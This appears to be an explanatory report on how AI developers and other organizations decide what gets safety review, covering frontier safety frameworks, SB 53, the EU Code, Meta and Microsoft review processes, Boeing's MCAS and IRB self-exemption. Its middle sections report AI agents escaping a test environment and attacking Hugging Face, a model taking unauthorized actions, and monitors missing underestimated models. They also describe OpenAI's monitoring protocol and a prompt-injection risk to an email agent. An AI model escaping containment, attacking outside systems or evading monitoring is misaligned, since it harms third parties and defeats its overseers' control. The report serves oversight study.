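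Loose wording can be useful because a strict definition of "significant" would soon be out of date. But some companies have also added a trigger that requires no judgment, such as a fixed date.

### OpenAI's second framework, and the other companies

OpenAI now has two overlapping policies. It announced its Frontier Governance Framework on May 28 and described the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

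The newer policy instead covers models that meet the legal definitions in California and the European Union, which depend partly on the amount of computing power used in training. It applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally and only "in some cases" to internal ones, where the concern is that a model might get around the company's oversight. The severity threshold is much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. The list of risks includes harmful manipulation, so persuasion is covered again under a different name. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing before, which would leave reviewers with little evidence on the subject at launch.

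OpenAI may "from time to time" run lighter tests on models already in use, for example when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed. It also says that new integrations that materially increase risk may be grounds for revising a model's report under European law. The September update fits this wording better than it fits the older framework, though a person still has to decide what is material.

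Early policies called for evaluations at similar times. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that three companies typically planned evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment. The companies now differ more in what triggers a review. The table describes the policies that Meta, xAI and Microsoft published in 2025, which they may have revised since.

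| Policy | What starts a review | Later changes and internal use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | A deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, if existing safeguards don't address the risk | Covers significant new features and major agents that only staff use |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | External deployment of a model that meets the legal definitions | Lighter tests at trigger points; internal use "in some cases" |
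| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (2026) | A date, every three to six months, or a release significantly more capable than any model analyzed before | The regular reports include some models that only staff use |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (2026) | A new model, or an update that a lighter check finds to be sufficiently more capable | Since September 2025, large-scale internal use of models that reach its thresholds for AI research |
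| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (2025) | A model or system that matches or exceeds the most advanced ones | A model at the "critical" risk level stops in development |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (2025) | Deployment, for which a system must meet set scores, such as answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries | The criteria concern deployed systems |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework (2025) | Benchmark results that point to frontier-level abilities | Repeats the benchmarks at least every six months to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools |

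Anthropic and Microsoft both use time limits to trigger review. Under Microsoft's rule, the September update would be due for testing within six months, whether or not anyone had thought it significant, but customers might have been using it for half a year by then. OpenAI's rule depends on judgment, so it could prompt testing of the same update before launch or not at all. The two kinds of trigger would work well together, since scheduled testing would cover updates that a team had wrongly judged insignificant, while a team could still call for earlier testing when an update needed it.

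### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any the developer uses for later fine-tuning or other material changes. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model, or "substantially modified" version of an existing one, on or before the day they deploy it.

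The law also requires developers to explain in their frameworks how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk of a model circumventing oversight, and how they review those risks before using a model extensively themselves. But the legislature left the design of the review to each company. It also did not define when a modification becomes substantial, so the September team would still face its third question, only in different terms.

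The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training uses more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Californian figure. Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI follows and Meta declined to sign in 2025. Signatories carry out a full risk assessment before putting such a model on the European market, and lighter tests at trigger points, which can include changes to the tools the model can use.

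The Code also lets a company skip some of the work, including the six-monthly update of its report on a model, if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed. For each type of risk, the company must foresee no materially different way for harm to happen. The new model must not score higher than the old one on quick benchmark tests of the risk by more than a negligible margin. And there must be no known difference between the models, such as in their abilities or access to tools, that could reasonably be expected to increase the risk.

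The last condition matters most for the September update. If testers ran the quick benchmarks in short sessions without the new server tool, the scores would match March's exactly. Everyone on the team would still know that the tools and running time had changed, so the exemption should not apply unless someone concludes that the change adds no foreseeable risk. The company makes that comparison itself, although European regulators can question it afterwards.

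### Arguments over a label

In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model. It published the model card, Google's term for a system card, about three weeks later. Google told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and would not get a system card. The following day, OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, which promises to cover every frontier model released externally. The framework gives o1 and o3 as examples of frontier models but does not define the term.

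OpenAI had a better reason than Google for not publishing a card. It already offered models that reasoned better than GPT-4.1, and a weaker model is unlikely to be the first to cross a threshold. Google's "experimental" label had less to do with risk, because people outside the company were already using the model, and an experimental model can do them the same damage as a finished one. Without a card, the public could not check either company's judgment about risk when it mattered, though a missing card does not show that there was no review.

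A dispute in 2026 was over the wording of a single table. In February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, complained that OpenAI had not put in place the misalignment protections its own framework requires at that level. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so the group argued that OpenAI had broken the law, which carries penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

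In the table's safeguards column for High cybersecurity, OpenAI lists protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" without conditions. In the risk column, it describes models that could get past its technical barriers and monitoring "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only when a model had both abilities. It told Fortune that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group.

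The Midas Project has the stronger case based on the wording alone. OpenAI's reading does fit the requirement's purpose, since a model that can't act alone for long is less likely to evade monitoring. But long-range autonomy is only a Research Category, and OpenAI had no direct way of measuring it, which makes an exception that depends on it very hard for an outsider to check.

GPT-5.3-Codex went through formal review, so it was not a screened-out case. The two sides disagreed about how much the review had to require. The episode also shows an awkward side effect of SB 53, which gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vaguer policies because the company can be fined for failing to follow its own.

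### Training and internal use after August 2026

Most of these rules concern deployment, so they left much of what happens inside a company to other arrangements. That changed at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that in July, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and four other services that OpenAI did not name. A few weeks later, the company began to suspect that Astra, a model still in development, might be its first to reach a Critical threshold.

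On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and started monitoring the model whenever it acts as an agent, including during training and evaluation. Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

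OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. The post also admits that OpenAI had previously focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, mainly internal deployments and the largest training runs, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools.

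The model that escaped was in one of the gaps. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports the explanation given by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the model was not being monitored because the company had underestimated what it could do. OpenAI had answered the second question from the September example wrongly, and it had relied on that estimate to decide whether to monitor the model.

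OpenAI's new rule relies less on estimates. It requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluation with tools, for any model at least as capable as its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, the requirement covers every use with tools. Automated detectors examine the model's internal activity at each token, a small unit of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the likely violation is serious, the system pages safety, security and research staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, which might explain why a company would have wanted to monitor only some of its work.

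None of this is formal review in the sense used here. An alert goes to on-call staff, who have minutes to decide whether it is real, and OpenAI's posts on Astra from August 7 to September 1 do not mention the Safety Advisory Group. The change means more of the company's internal work produces evidence that a reviewer could use, but it does not by itself send any of that evidence to a reviewer.

*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) contrasted OpenAI's pause with Anthropic's position at the time, which was that its guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behavior that might require a pause. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed a similar pause. After late-July reports of two incidents, it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. One incident involved unauthorized actions by its model Claude Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following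 rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

### The first Critical model

OpenAI restarted its large training run on August 28. On September 1, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and built working attacks from them. OpenAI also judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. The rollout began within days, according to a September 8 report by Fortune (2026).

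In version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any of its models reached the Critical level. If a model did reach that level, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard.

On August 18 OpenAI wrote that it "expected" to update the framework, which is weaker than a promise. Two weeks later, before making the update, it designated Astra as Critical under the existing framework. Version 2 was apparently still the latest version in early December 2026.

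Whether OpenAI kept its commitment to halt is harder to judge. It stopped the Astra work that fell short of its new controls and continued the rest, including smaller training runs. If the controls it announced in August count as a specified Critical standard, it was entitled to continue, but the framework has no rule about where such a standard must appear or who must approve it. A skeptic could fairly complain that OpenAI promised to halt when the danger was hypothetical but only partly paused when it arrived. Still, OpenAI did delay its most valuable new model and accept the costs, which it would not have done if the framework had no force.

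OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes safety work in stages that start well before release. It begins with containing models in isolated environments during research, then covers testing alignment and monitoring behavior in internal deployment, and finally public release.

### The dispute over the preparedness team

While the company was tightening these controls, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

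According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), nobody disputes that senior staff within existing teams have taken responsibility for separate subjects. The two accounts differ on whether this still amounts to a preparedness team. The outlet published its first version without asking OpenAI for comment and later acknowledged that it should have asked. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led the team since February, stayed at OpenAI to work on AI systems that improve themselves.

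Dividing the work could help, because specialists who sit with the engineers building a model may notice problems that a separate office would only read about. It could also mean that a concern touching two subjects, such as a model whose cyber skills matter mainly because it can act alone for a long time, now has two owners or none. The people judging the risk may also be under more pressure to launch on time.

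Outsiders can't tell which of these has happened, even by reading the framework more carefully. Version 2 left open who writes the Capabilities Report, so OpenAI could reassign the job without changing the policy. The same is true of most decisions in the September example. A framework sets the standard that a team is supposed to apply, but it doesn't record how often teams applied it, how many updates they judged insignificant, or whether anyone has ever brought an ambiguous case to the Safety Advisory Group. The disputes over GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.3-Codex became public because both were named, public products, but nobody outside OpenAI knew that its monitoring had a gap until a model had gone through it.

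## When teams classify the risk of their own work

In the September example, the product team had to judge whether its own update was significant. Similarly, in many organizations, the people who want to launch something describe it, usually on a form, and their description determines how closely anyone else examines it. They are therefore screening their own work when they fill in the form, though it may feel like paperwork.

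Suppose a team is adding memory of past conversations to a chatbot. On the form, the team could describe this as "improved personalization" or write that the chatbot will remember what teenagers tell it about their health. Both descriptions are true, but the one about teenagers would prompt questions, while the other might go through without anyone reading it.

Companies have good reason to ask a team to classify the risk of its own work, since a central safety office would have to get the facts from that team anyway. But the team wants to launch, and it may know little about the risks it is asked about. It may answer wrongly because that suits it or because it misunderstood the question. Clearer questions can reduce misunderstandings, which punishing dishonesty cannot, but they won't do much to make a reluctant team disclose a risk.

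Meta and Microsoft both run systems of this kind for their products. Public information shows how they work, but not how often errors occur. There is better evidence on errors in aircraft certification and research ethics, because people in those fields have compared applicants' descriptions with what others found.

### Meta's instant decisions

Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Since 2012 it has had an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, over how it handles personal information. Current and former employees say this agreement is why its products need privacy reviews. For years, teams of people also checked whether a new feature could harm minors or spread misleading or toxic content. A product team could not send an update to billions of users until these risk assessors approved it.

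In May 2025, NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* described a different process, set out in internal company documents. The product team describes its project in a questionnaire. In most cases it then gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which identifies the areas of risk and lists what the team must do about them. Before launching, the team itself verifies that it has met these requirements.

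Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments in this way. People would still review some projects, such as those with new risks or those where a team wanted more advice. But manual review would no longer be the default, and the product team would decide whether to ask for it. According to the documents, Meta was considering automated reviews even in sensitive areas, including AI safety, risks to young people, and what the company calls integrity, which covers violent content and falsehoods.

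Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to put privacy first. Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. He said some earlier self-assessments at the company had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Krieger left well before the change, so he was describing older forms, but those also relied on teams to assess themselves. An anonymous former executive expected less opposition before launch to lead to more harm afterward. An employee close to the review process called the change "fairly irresponsible". People whose work is being automated have a stake in the outcome, but they also know best what problems that work used to catch.

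Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues", and audited the automated decisions. Katie Harbath, who spent ten years working on public policy at Facebook, thought that a company wanting both speed and quality would have to use more AI, with people checking it.

Meta's reply is compatible with the documents, since a new button color in an app for teenagers could fall under youth risk and still be harmless. But the reply depends on projects being correctly identified as low-risk, which is the step Meta's critics worry about. In most cases, this is now based on the questionnaire. Meta could reach 90% because nearly all of its projects are trivial or because it defines low-risk broadly, and the percentage doesn't show which.

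EMARKETER's *Meta to automate risk assessments and project launch decisions, reducing human oversight* cites an earlier report by the news site The Information that privacy teams might also lose their authority to delay launches, which would leave them able only to advise. An internal announcement placed decisions about products and user data in the European Union with Meta's European headquarters in Ireland. Meta has not published a comparison of the Irish office's decisions with those of the automated process. If the Irish office has stopped features that the automated process let through elsewhere, such a comparison would be some of the best evidence available on what the questionnaire misses.

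Meta gave its own account ten months later in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026). Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, wrote that the old privacy review had become a company-wide Risk Review program "with AI at its core". Meta conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year, and experts had often spent hours gathering information and completing forms before a review could start. AI now fills in key documents in advance, lists the requirements that apply, scans product proposals, and looks for problems while engineers are still writing the code. The goal is a culture in which "manual processes are the fallback — not the default".

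Scanning the code could improve on the questionnaire, because an AI system can find features that engineers forgot to mention or chose to leave out. The pre-filled forms are harder to judge. If the system draws on the team's own planning documents, it will repeat the team's view of the project, and a busy engineer may approve a plausible answer without much thought.

Protti also writes that in most cases AI does a first pass while experts double-check for accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with the process on the 2025 slide, in which most teams received an instant decision and went ahead. Meta may have added human checks since then, or experts may audit some decisions afterward. Protti gives no figures for how often the AI is wrong or an expert overrules it.

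With so many reviews, even a low error rate means many missed cases. If Meta did 20,000 reviews a year and automated 90% of them, the system would decide 18,000. If it wrongly treated 1% of those as low-risk, 180 projects a year would launch without the scrutiny they needed. The 20,000 and the 1% are illustrative.

*Does Meta Care About User Safety?* (Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025), written for the privacy advocacy group EPIC, argues that AI is not suited to assessing these risks at all. This claim is hard to test without knowing how many risks the human reviewers missed, and Meta has not published that figure either. An AI system that reads all 20,000 proposals carefully could well do better than a few tired people who skim them. The stronger complaint is that Meta has asked the public to trust AI in place of human reviewers without releasing the audits it says it carries out.

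### Microsoft's Sensitive Uses reviews

Microsoft relies on a list of triggers. According to Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, its submission to an international reporting scheme, a team must notify the company's Office of Responsible AI about any "sensitive use". Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) gives the criteria. A team has a sensitive use if people could foreseeably use or misuse the system in a way that leads to one of these results:

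- a consequential effect on someone's legal status or life opportunities, as with a system that decides who gets health care first
- significant physical or psychological injury, as with safety alerts in a factory
- a restriction of human rights, as with cameras in public places that could discourage people from assembling

This test is demanding because the word "misuse" requires engineers to imagine what a hostile or careless stranger might do with a product, as well as describe what they meant it to do.

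Since 2019 the Sensitive Uses team has processed more than 1,900 submissions. More than 450 of them, almost a quarter, arrived between July 2025 and June 2026. Over 30% of that year's cases involved AI agents or similarly autonomous systems, and nearly 30% were systems built for particular customers, often in health care.

The increase could mean that Microsoft is building more sensitive products, or that more of its staff recognize them. Over the same year, the company increased its support for employees who build custom systems, and they submitted about 30% of the cases. A group that gets more training in what to report may well report more, whether or not its work is riskier. The total also excludes cases that teams should have reported to the office but didn't.

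Microsoft also ran nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features in the same twelve months. Its sorting process is closer to Meta's. Employees answer a small set of "fact-based questions", and software directs them to the requirements that apply. Microsoft says it has added quality controls so that the level of assessment fits the product.

Asking teams for facts is sensible because they may be poorly placed to judge whether their own product is high-risk. Someone else can check their answer to a factual question such as "Can it send an email without the user's approval?" Microsoft sent Copilot Cowork, an AI agent that sends emails and manages calendars for office workers, for a Sensitive Uses review because it could act on a user's behalf. An engineer who read only the three kinds of harm might not have thought that an office assistant fitted any of them.

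The reviewers and Microsoft's red team identified several dangers, including that someone could hide instructions to the agent in a web page. The product team ran its own tests for these. It also made the agent ask for approval before sending or changing anything, unless the user had already given permission. Microsoft released Cowork to a limited group in late March 2026 and more widely in June.

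A review of Copilot Health, which answers medical questions, raised the problem that users may leave out important details. Someone who asks about a sore calf may not think to mention a recent long-haul flight, and a reply that is correct for most people could then be dangerous. The team designed the product to ask follow-up questions, and in May 2026 Microsoft offered it first to selected American adults.

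In both cases the reviewers appear to have worked with the product team on specific dangers, which a form can't do. But Microsoft chose which cases to describe, and it doesn't break down the 450 by outcome, so outsiders can't tell how many it approved unchanged, altered or rejected. However, Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reported in 2023 that the company said it had declined to build and deploy certain AI applications.

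### How Boeing described MCAS

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed off the coast of Indonesia on October 29, 2018, and another crashed in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people. In both, a faulty reading from a single type of sensor led flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to repeatedly push the nose down until the pilots lost control.

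The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify an airliner before it can carry passengers. It doesn't have the staff to inspect everything, so it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer's employees. The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds* reports that the FAA's Boeing oversight office had 42 people, compared with 1,500 company representatives. Boeing's 737 MAX was a new version of a plane that had been flying for about fifty years. For such updates, the FAA relied on the manufacturer to identify significant changes, according to the inspector general's final report as quoted in The Columbian.

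The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, which audits the FAA, compiled a timeline of what Boeing told the regulator (Department of Transportation OIG, 2020). At a technical meeting in May 2012, Boeing presented 482 slides, with only two lines of text about MCAS (Insurance Journal, 2020). Boeing described MCAS as a minor modification to an existing system that would operate only at higher speeds.

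Boeing staff knew that their description of the MCAS software could affect its certification. Investigators for a House of Representatives committee found a 2013 email from a meeting about the wording. Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says* quotes the email's warning that if Boeing emphasized MCAS as a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". Boeing described MCAS as an addition to Speed Trim, a system that earlier 737s already had.

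In 2016 Boeing decided that MCAS had to work across a wide range of speeds, including in normal flight. It also greatly increased how far the software could lower the nose by itself. Boeing did not submit certification documents to the FAA on these changes, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). Boeing had told the FAA staff involved in flight testing, but the engineers responsible for certifying the plane did not know, as Courthouse News reported. They were relying on a description from 2012 that was no longer accurate, and they had no reason to ask for a new one.

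Pilots also lost a chance to notice the redesign. According to AirInsight, the House investigators found that within hours of the redesign's approval, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove references to MCAS from the flight crew manual, and the FAA agreed.

The plane as a whole went through one of the most elaborate formal reviews in any industry, but the enlarged MCAS was screened out of closer review. A 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation OIG concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, and that the FAA had still significantly misunderstood the software. The agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Krisher (2020) reported that Boeing and the FAA had both said the certification complied with the regulations. That defense is weaker than it sounds, because the process let the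 manufacturer say what was worth examining.

Investigators disagreed about how far to blame deceit. *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), written by the House Transportation Committee's Democratic majority staff, cited a "lack of transparency on the part of Boeing's management" along with engineering mistakes and poor oversight. The inspector general put more weight on gaps in the FAA's guidance and in communication. The 2013 email supports the committee's view, because in it someone linked a choice of words to the amount of scrutiny that would follow, but one email can't show that every later omission was deliberate. Vaughan found no equally clear sign of misconduct in NASA's O-ring decisions.

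An honest engineer could have produced much the same result. In 2012, when the software was meant to operate only in rare conditions, "minor modification" was a defensible description. The process had no reliable way of reassessing that description after the design changed. The inspector general made 14 recommendations, including that the FAA update its rule on changed products to deal with new technology added to old aircraft. The FAA agreed to all 14, but the inspector general's office still lists that one as open.

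### Researchers who exempt their own studies

Boeing is a single failure, so it can't show how often self-classification goes wrong in ordinary use. Universities have some figures on that. In the United States, institutional review boards examine the ethics of research on people before it begins. Federal rules exempt many low-risk studies, such as surveys and interviews, but somebody has to decide whether a particular study qualifies.

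The US health department, HHS, recommends that researchers not decide alone whether their own studies are exempt from review, because they have a conflict of interest, but it doesn't forbid this. A university may let researchers start work as soon as they have filed a completed checklist of simple yes-or-no questions, provided that the answers lead to correct decisions. UC Merced's *Self Exemption Determination* (2022) lets researchers exempt their own studies in four categories, with some exceptions, and the university's board does not review studies that qualify. Iowa State University's *Exempt Review Wizard* (2024) warns that the online tool's result is correct only if every answer is accurate.

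A group of federal agencies and research institutions tested such a tool between 2014 and 2017. Researchers at ten universities entered 542 studies, and each university's board judged the same studies independently. The table shows the results from the Association for Psychological Science's *Using an Automated Wizard to Process Minimal-Risk Research*. Some counts are approximate because they are calculated from percentages.

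| What happened to the study | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| The tool flagged it for closer review, for example because it involved children or prisoners | about 160 |
| The tool flagged the answers because the researcher seemed to have trouble with basic definitions | 120 |
| The tool reached a decision and the board agreed | about 214 |
| The tool reached a decision and the board disagreed | about 50 |

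This pilot is usually summarized as showing that the tool and the boards agreed on 81% of the 264 fully processed studies. The Association for Psychological Science suggests the true figure might be as high as 94%. That estimate sets aside at least 10 cases in which a university was stricter than the rules required, and up to 23 in which the researcher had misunderstood the categories.

In the 10, the boards were asking for more than the law did, so it is fair to set them aside. The 23 are the errors a company would want to know about. They make up about 9% of the processed studies, even though the tool had already removed the ones it could recognize as difficult. The published figures don't show how many of the 50 studies the tool had wrongly excused from review, so the disagreements may not all have been dangerous.

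The 120 studies flagged over definitions are more worrying. They made up more than a fifth of the researchers' entries, and the problem was whether a project was "research" or involved "human subjects", which determines whether the rules apply at all. The researchers were describing their own work in officially defined terms, while an engineer deciding whether a new feature is "significant" has less guidance.

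The pilot probably shows self-classification at its best, because the board was going to examine every study and researchers had little to gain from a convenient answer. Its results reflect honest confusion and provide almost no evidence of how researchers would answer if they stood to benefit from misclassifying their work. The tool also failed to screen properly for sensitive information, such as criminal activity or drug use, in studies that could identify people. Its designers later added questions about this and limited the tool to simpler kinds of research.

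Such tools are attractive because they save reviewers time. At the University of Wisconsin–Madison, staff were spending the equivalent of a full-time job on requests that mostly didn't need review. Many were projects to improve hospital care that did not count as research. In 2013 the university began letting project leaders certify this themselves. *Self-certification Tool Formalizes Process to Decide Between QI and Research* (2017) reports that submissions to the review board fell by 30% in the first year and another 30% in the second, which would leave about half the original number. The board used the time it saved on studies that needed it.

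A few people wrongly certified that their projects were not research, and another office caught the mistakes. Gretchen Anding, who helped run the system, used those mistakes to improve the questions. But the university could count only the mistakes that the other office caught, and for the first four years it lacked even basic data on who was using the tool.

Reviewing everything also has drawbacks. *An Assessment of the Human Subjects Protection Review Process for Exempt Research* (Loe, Winkelman and Robertson, 2016) examined policies at the 50 leading research institutions and found a problem of "over-compliance," with many putting exempt studies through the same process as riskier ones. Christine DeLussey, who supervises ethics-board operations at a Philadelphia children's hospital, told Young (2019, *Suggestions for Improving Exempt Determinations by IRBs*) that some investigators request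 exemptions when they shouldn't, while others submit studies for review that could be exempt.

Even in a full review, reviewers still depend on the applicant's description. In *Risk Assessment of Medical Study Procedures*, Happo, Keränen and colleagues (2020) examined 349 study plans submitted to an ethics committee. The researchers who wrote the plans had assessed the risks of only 26% of the 1,510 procedures involved, and they covered physical risks six times as often as psychological ones. Happo and colleagues suggest that researchers may leave out the risks of procedures they expect participants to know already. NASA staff similarly overlooked the risks of foam damage.

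Public Health Ontario, a Canadian agency, uses a light screening process but keeps track of the projects it exempts from review. *A risk screening tool for ethical appraisal of evidence-generating initiatives* describes a form that scores each answer from 0 to 3. A project with a score of 1 goes to a single reviewer, and one with a score of 2 needs a full application and at least two reviewers. A project that scores 0 gets no review, but the ethics office keeps the form and periodically audits such projects, so a team that understates its risks may have its answers checked. Meta says it also audits its automated decisions, but the value of those audits depends on whether the auditors examine the product itself or only the questionnaire.

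### Chatbot rules that reviewers approved

The people who filled in a form are not to blame for every bad decision. In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document whose rules for the company's AI chatbots allowed them to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the examples after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman said the examples were erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies.

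According to Reuters, members of Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, as had its chief ethicist. Reviewers with the authority to stop the rules had therefore seen them and accepted the risk. A better screening questionnaire would have made no difference, because no product team had kept the rules from reviewers.

Several departments approved the document, and Meta removed the passages about children only when a reporter called. The document ran to more than 200 pages, so some approvers may have missed those passages, or they may have read them and seen nothing wrong. The case weakens an assumption common among critics of Meta's automated reviews, that a person would catch what the questionnaire misses.

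## Interviews and surveys of staff who handle AI risk

An outsider who reads a team's risk form can't see what the team left off it or which worries a colleague had already explained away. Since 2019, researchers have tried to find out by interviewing and surveying staff. Most have studied "responsible AI", the name technology companies give to work on bias, privacy, transparency and similar problems, so few of their interviewees dealt with weapons or cyberattacks. But many, like the hypothetical tester, had a concern about a product that someone more powerful wanted to launch.

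*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews from late 2019 with 26 people working on responsible AI, which was then so new that 11 of them were volunteering their time. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with staff whose job was to bring ethics into product development. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) let software engineers decide for themselves what counted as an ethical concern. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (Smith, Luka and colleagues, 2025) covers product managers, who set a team's priorities and get its work ready to ship.

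| Study | Who answered | How the researchers found them | What they asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakova and colleagues | 26 people at 19 organizations, 21 of them in the US | Referrals from earlier interviewees | Who is accountable for responsible AI, how performance reviews treat it, and what would help |
| Ali and colleagues | 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff at large companies | Messages to more than 150 people, plus referrals | Barriers to putting AI ethics into practice |
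| Widder and colleagues | 115 survey respondents, 21 of whom also gave interviews | Twitter, programming forums, a developer blog and a meetup | Any ethical concern about software they had worked on, and what happened next |
| Smith and colleagues | 25 interviewees and 303 survey respondents in product roles | A call sent out by a large technology company, referrals, and a website that pays people to take surveys | What helps or hinders responsible use of generative AI |

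### Knowing the right people

Rakova's interviewees relied on personal relationships to spread information and get work done. Several said that their own seniority made colleagues listen to their concerns. One took screenshots of a system's bad outputs and shared them with influential people in the company.

Staff in Ali's study did much the same. Dave (the researchers changed all names) would find out who had the most influence on a product team and make sure that person was in the room when he presented his results. Ayesha needed engineers' help but worried about messaging them too often. Ethics staff tended to work closely with teams that welcomed them, and sometimes gave up on teams that didn't. A company would presumably want them to focus on the less welcoming teams, since a team with no interest in risk is more likely to have missed one.

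These relationships also break easily. James, an intern at a large technology company, had three bosses in three months because the company kept reorganizing. Such changes can keep a concern from reaching senior staff even when no one decides to block it.

Informal routes sometimes work. At several organizations in Rakova's study, volunteers investigated possible bias in models being prepared for release, and their findings led each organization to set up a full-time team.

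### Calling the concern something else

Kate, who had done ethics work at several companies, told Ali's team that she very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers. She would tell them, "I'm here to help you make a better product." Some of Rakova's interviewees appealed to the company's reputation instead, asking in meetings, "What if ProPublica found out about ...?", a reference to the investigative news outlet. Others argued that fixing a problem before launch was cheaper than fixing it afterward.

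One of Widder's interviewees worried that a face identification system would be biased and useful for surveillance. He told his managers that the team had too few people to build it, and persuaded them to switch to an easier system that only checks whether two photographs show the same person. Anyone who later looked up why the project had changed might find only a staffing problem, and another team with more engineers would have no reason to avoid building the original system.

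Describing a risk as a quality defect isn't necessarily dishonest, because a model that works badly for some customers is a worse product. But it affects who handles the concern and what it competes with. The risk may go into a queue with hundreds of other defects, and the person sorting them may never learn that a colleague feared someone would get hurt. Concerns about a product's whole purpose are also much harder to describe this way than concerns about a fault in it.

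Widder's team found that this difference affected what happened to a concern. One engineer reported a possible error in a simulation of construction cranes. There had been several serious crane accidents, and the employer investigated thoroughly and found a data-entry mistake. The same engineer later objected to an intended feature because it rounded the coordinates of houses, which could wrongly deny their owners insurance. The engineer suggested marking borderline houses for further checks. The client refused, and a manager threatened to fire the engineer, who quit.

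### The demand for numbers

When Ali's interviewees showed engineers tools for checking whether a model treats groups of people fairly, the engineers wanted to know what score to aim for, and often there was no accepted answer. One interviewee remembered them asking, "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?"

James's job was to find evidence that his company's platform was causing real-world harm. The evidence had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving the platform alone than by slowing its growth. He saw nothing that convincing while he was there, and the company's data systems weren't well suited to finding it. By default, the company kept building features that increased use of the platform.

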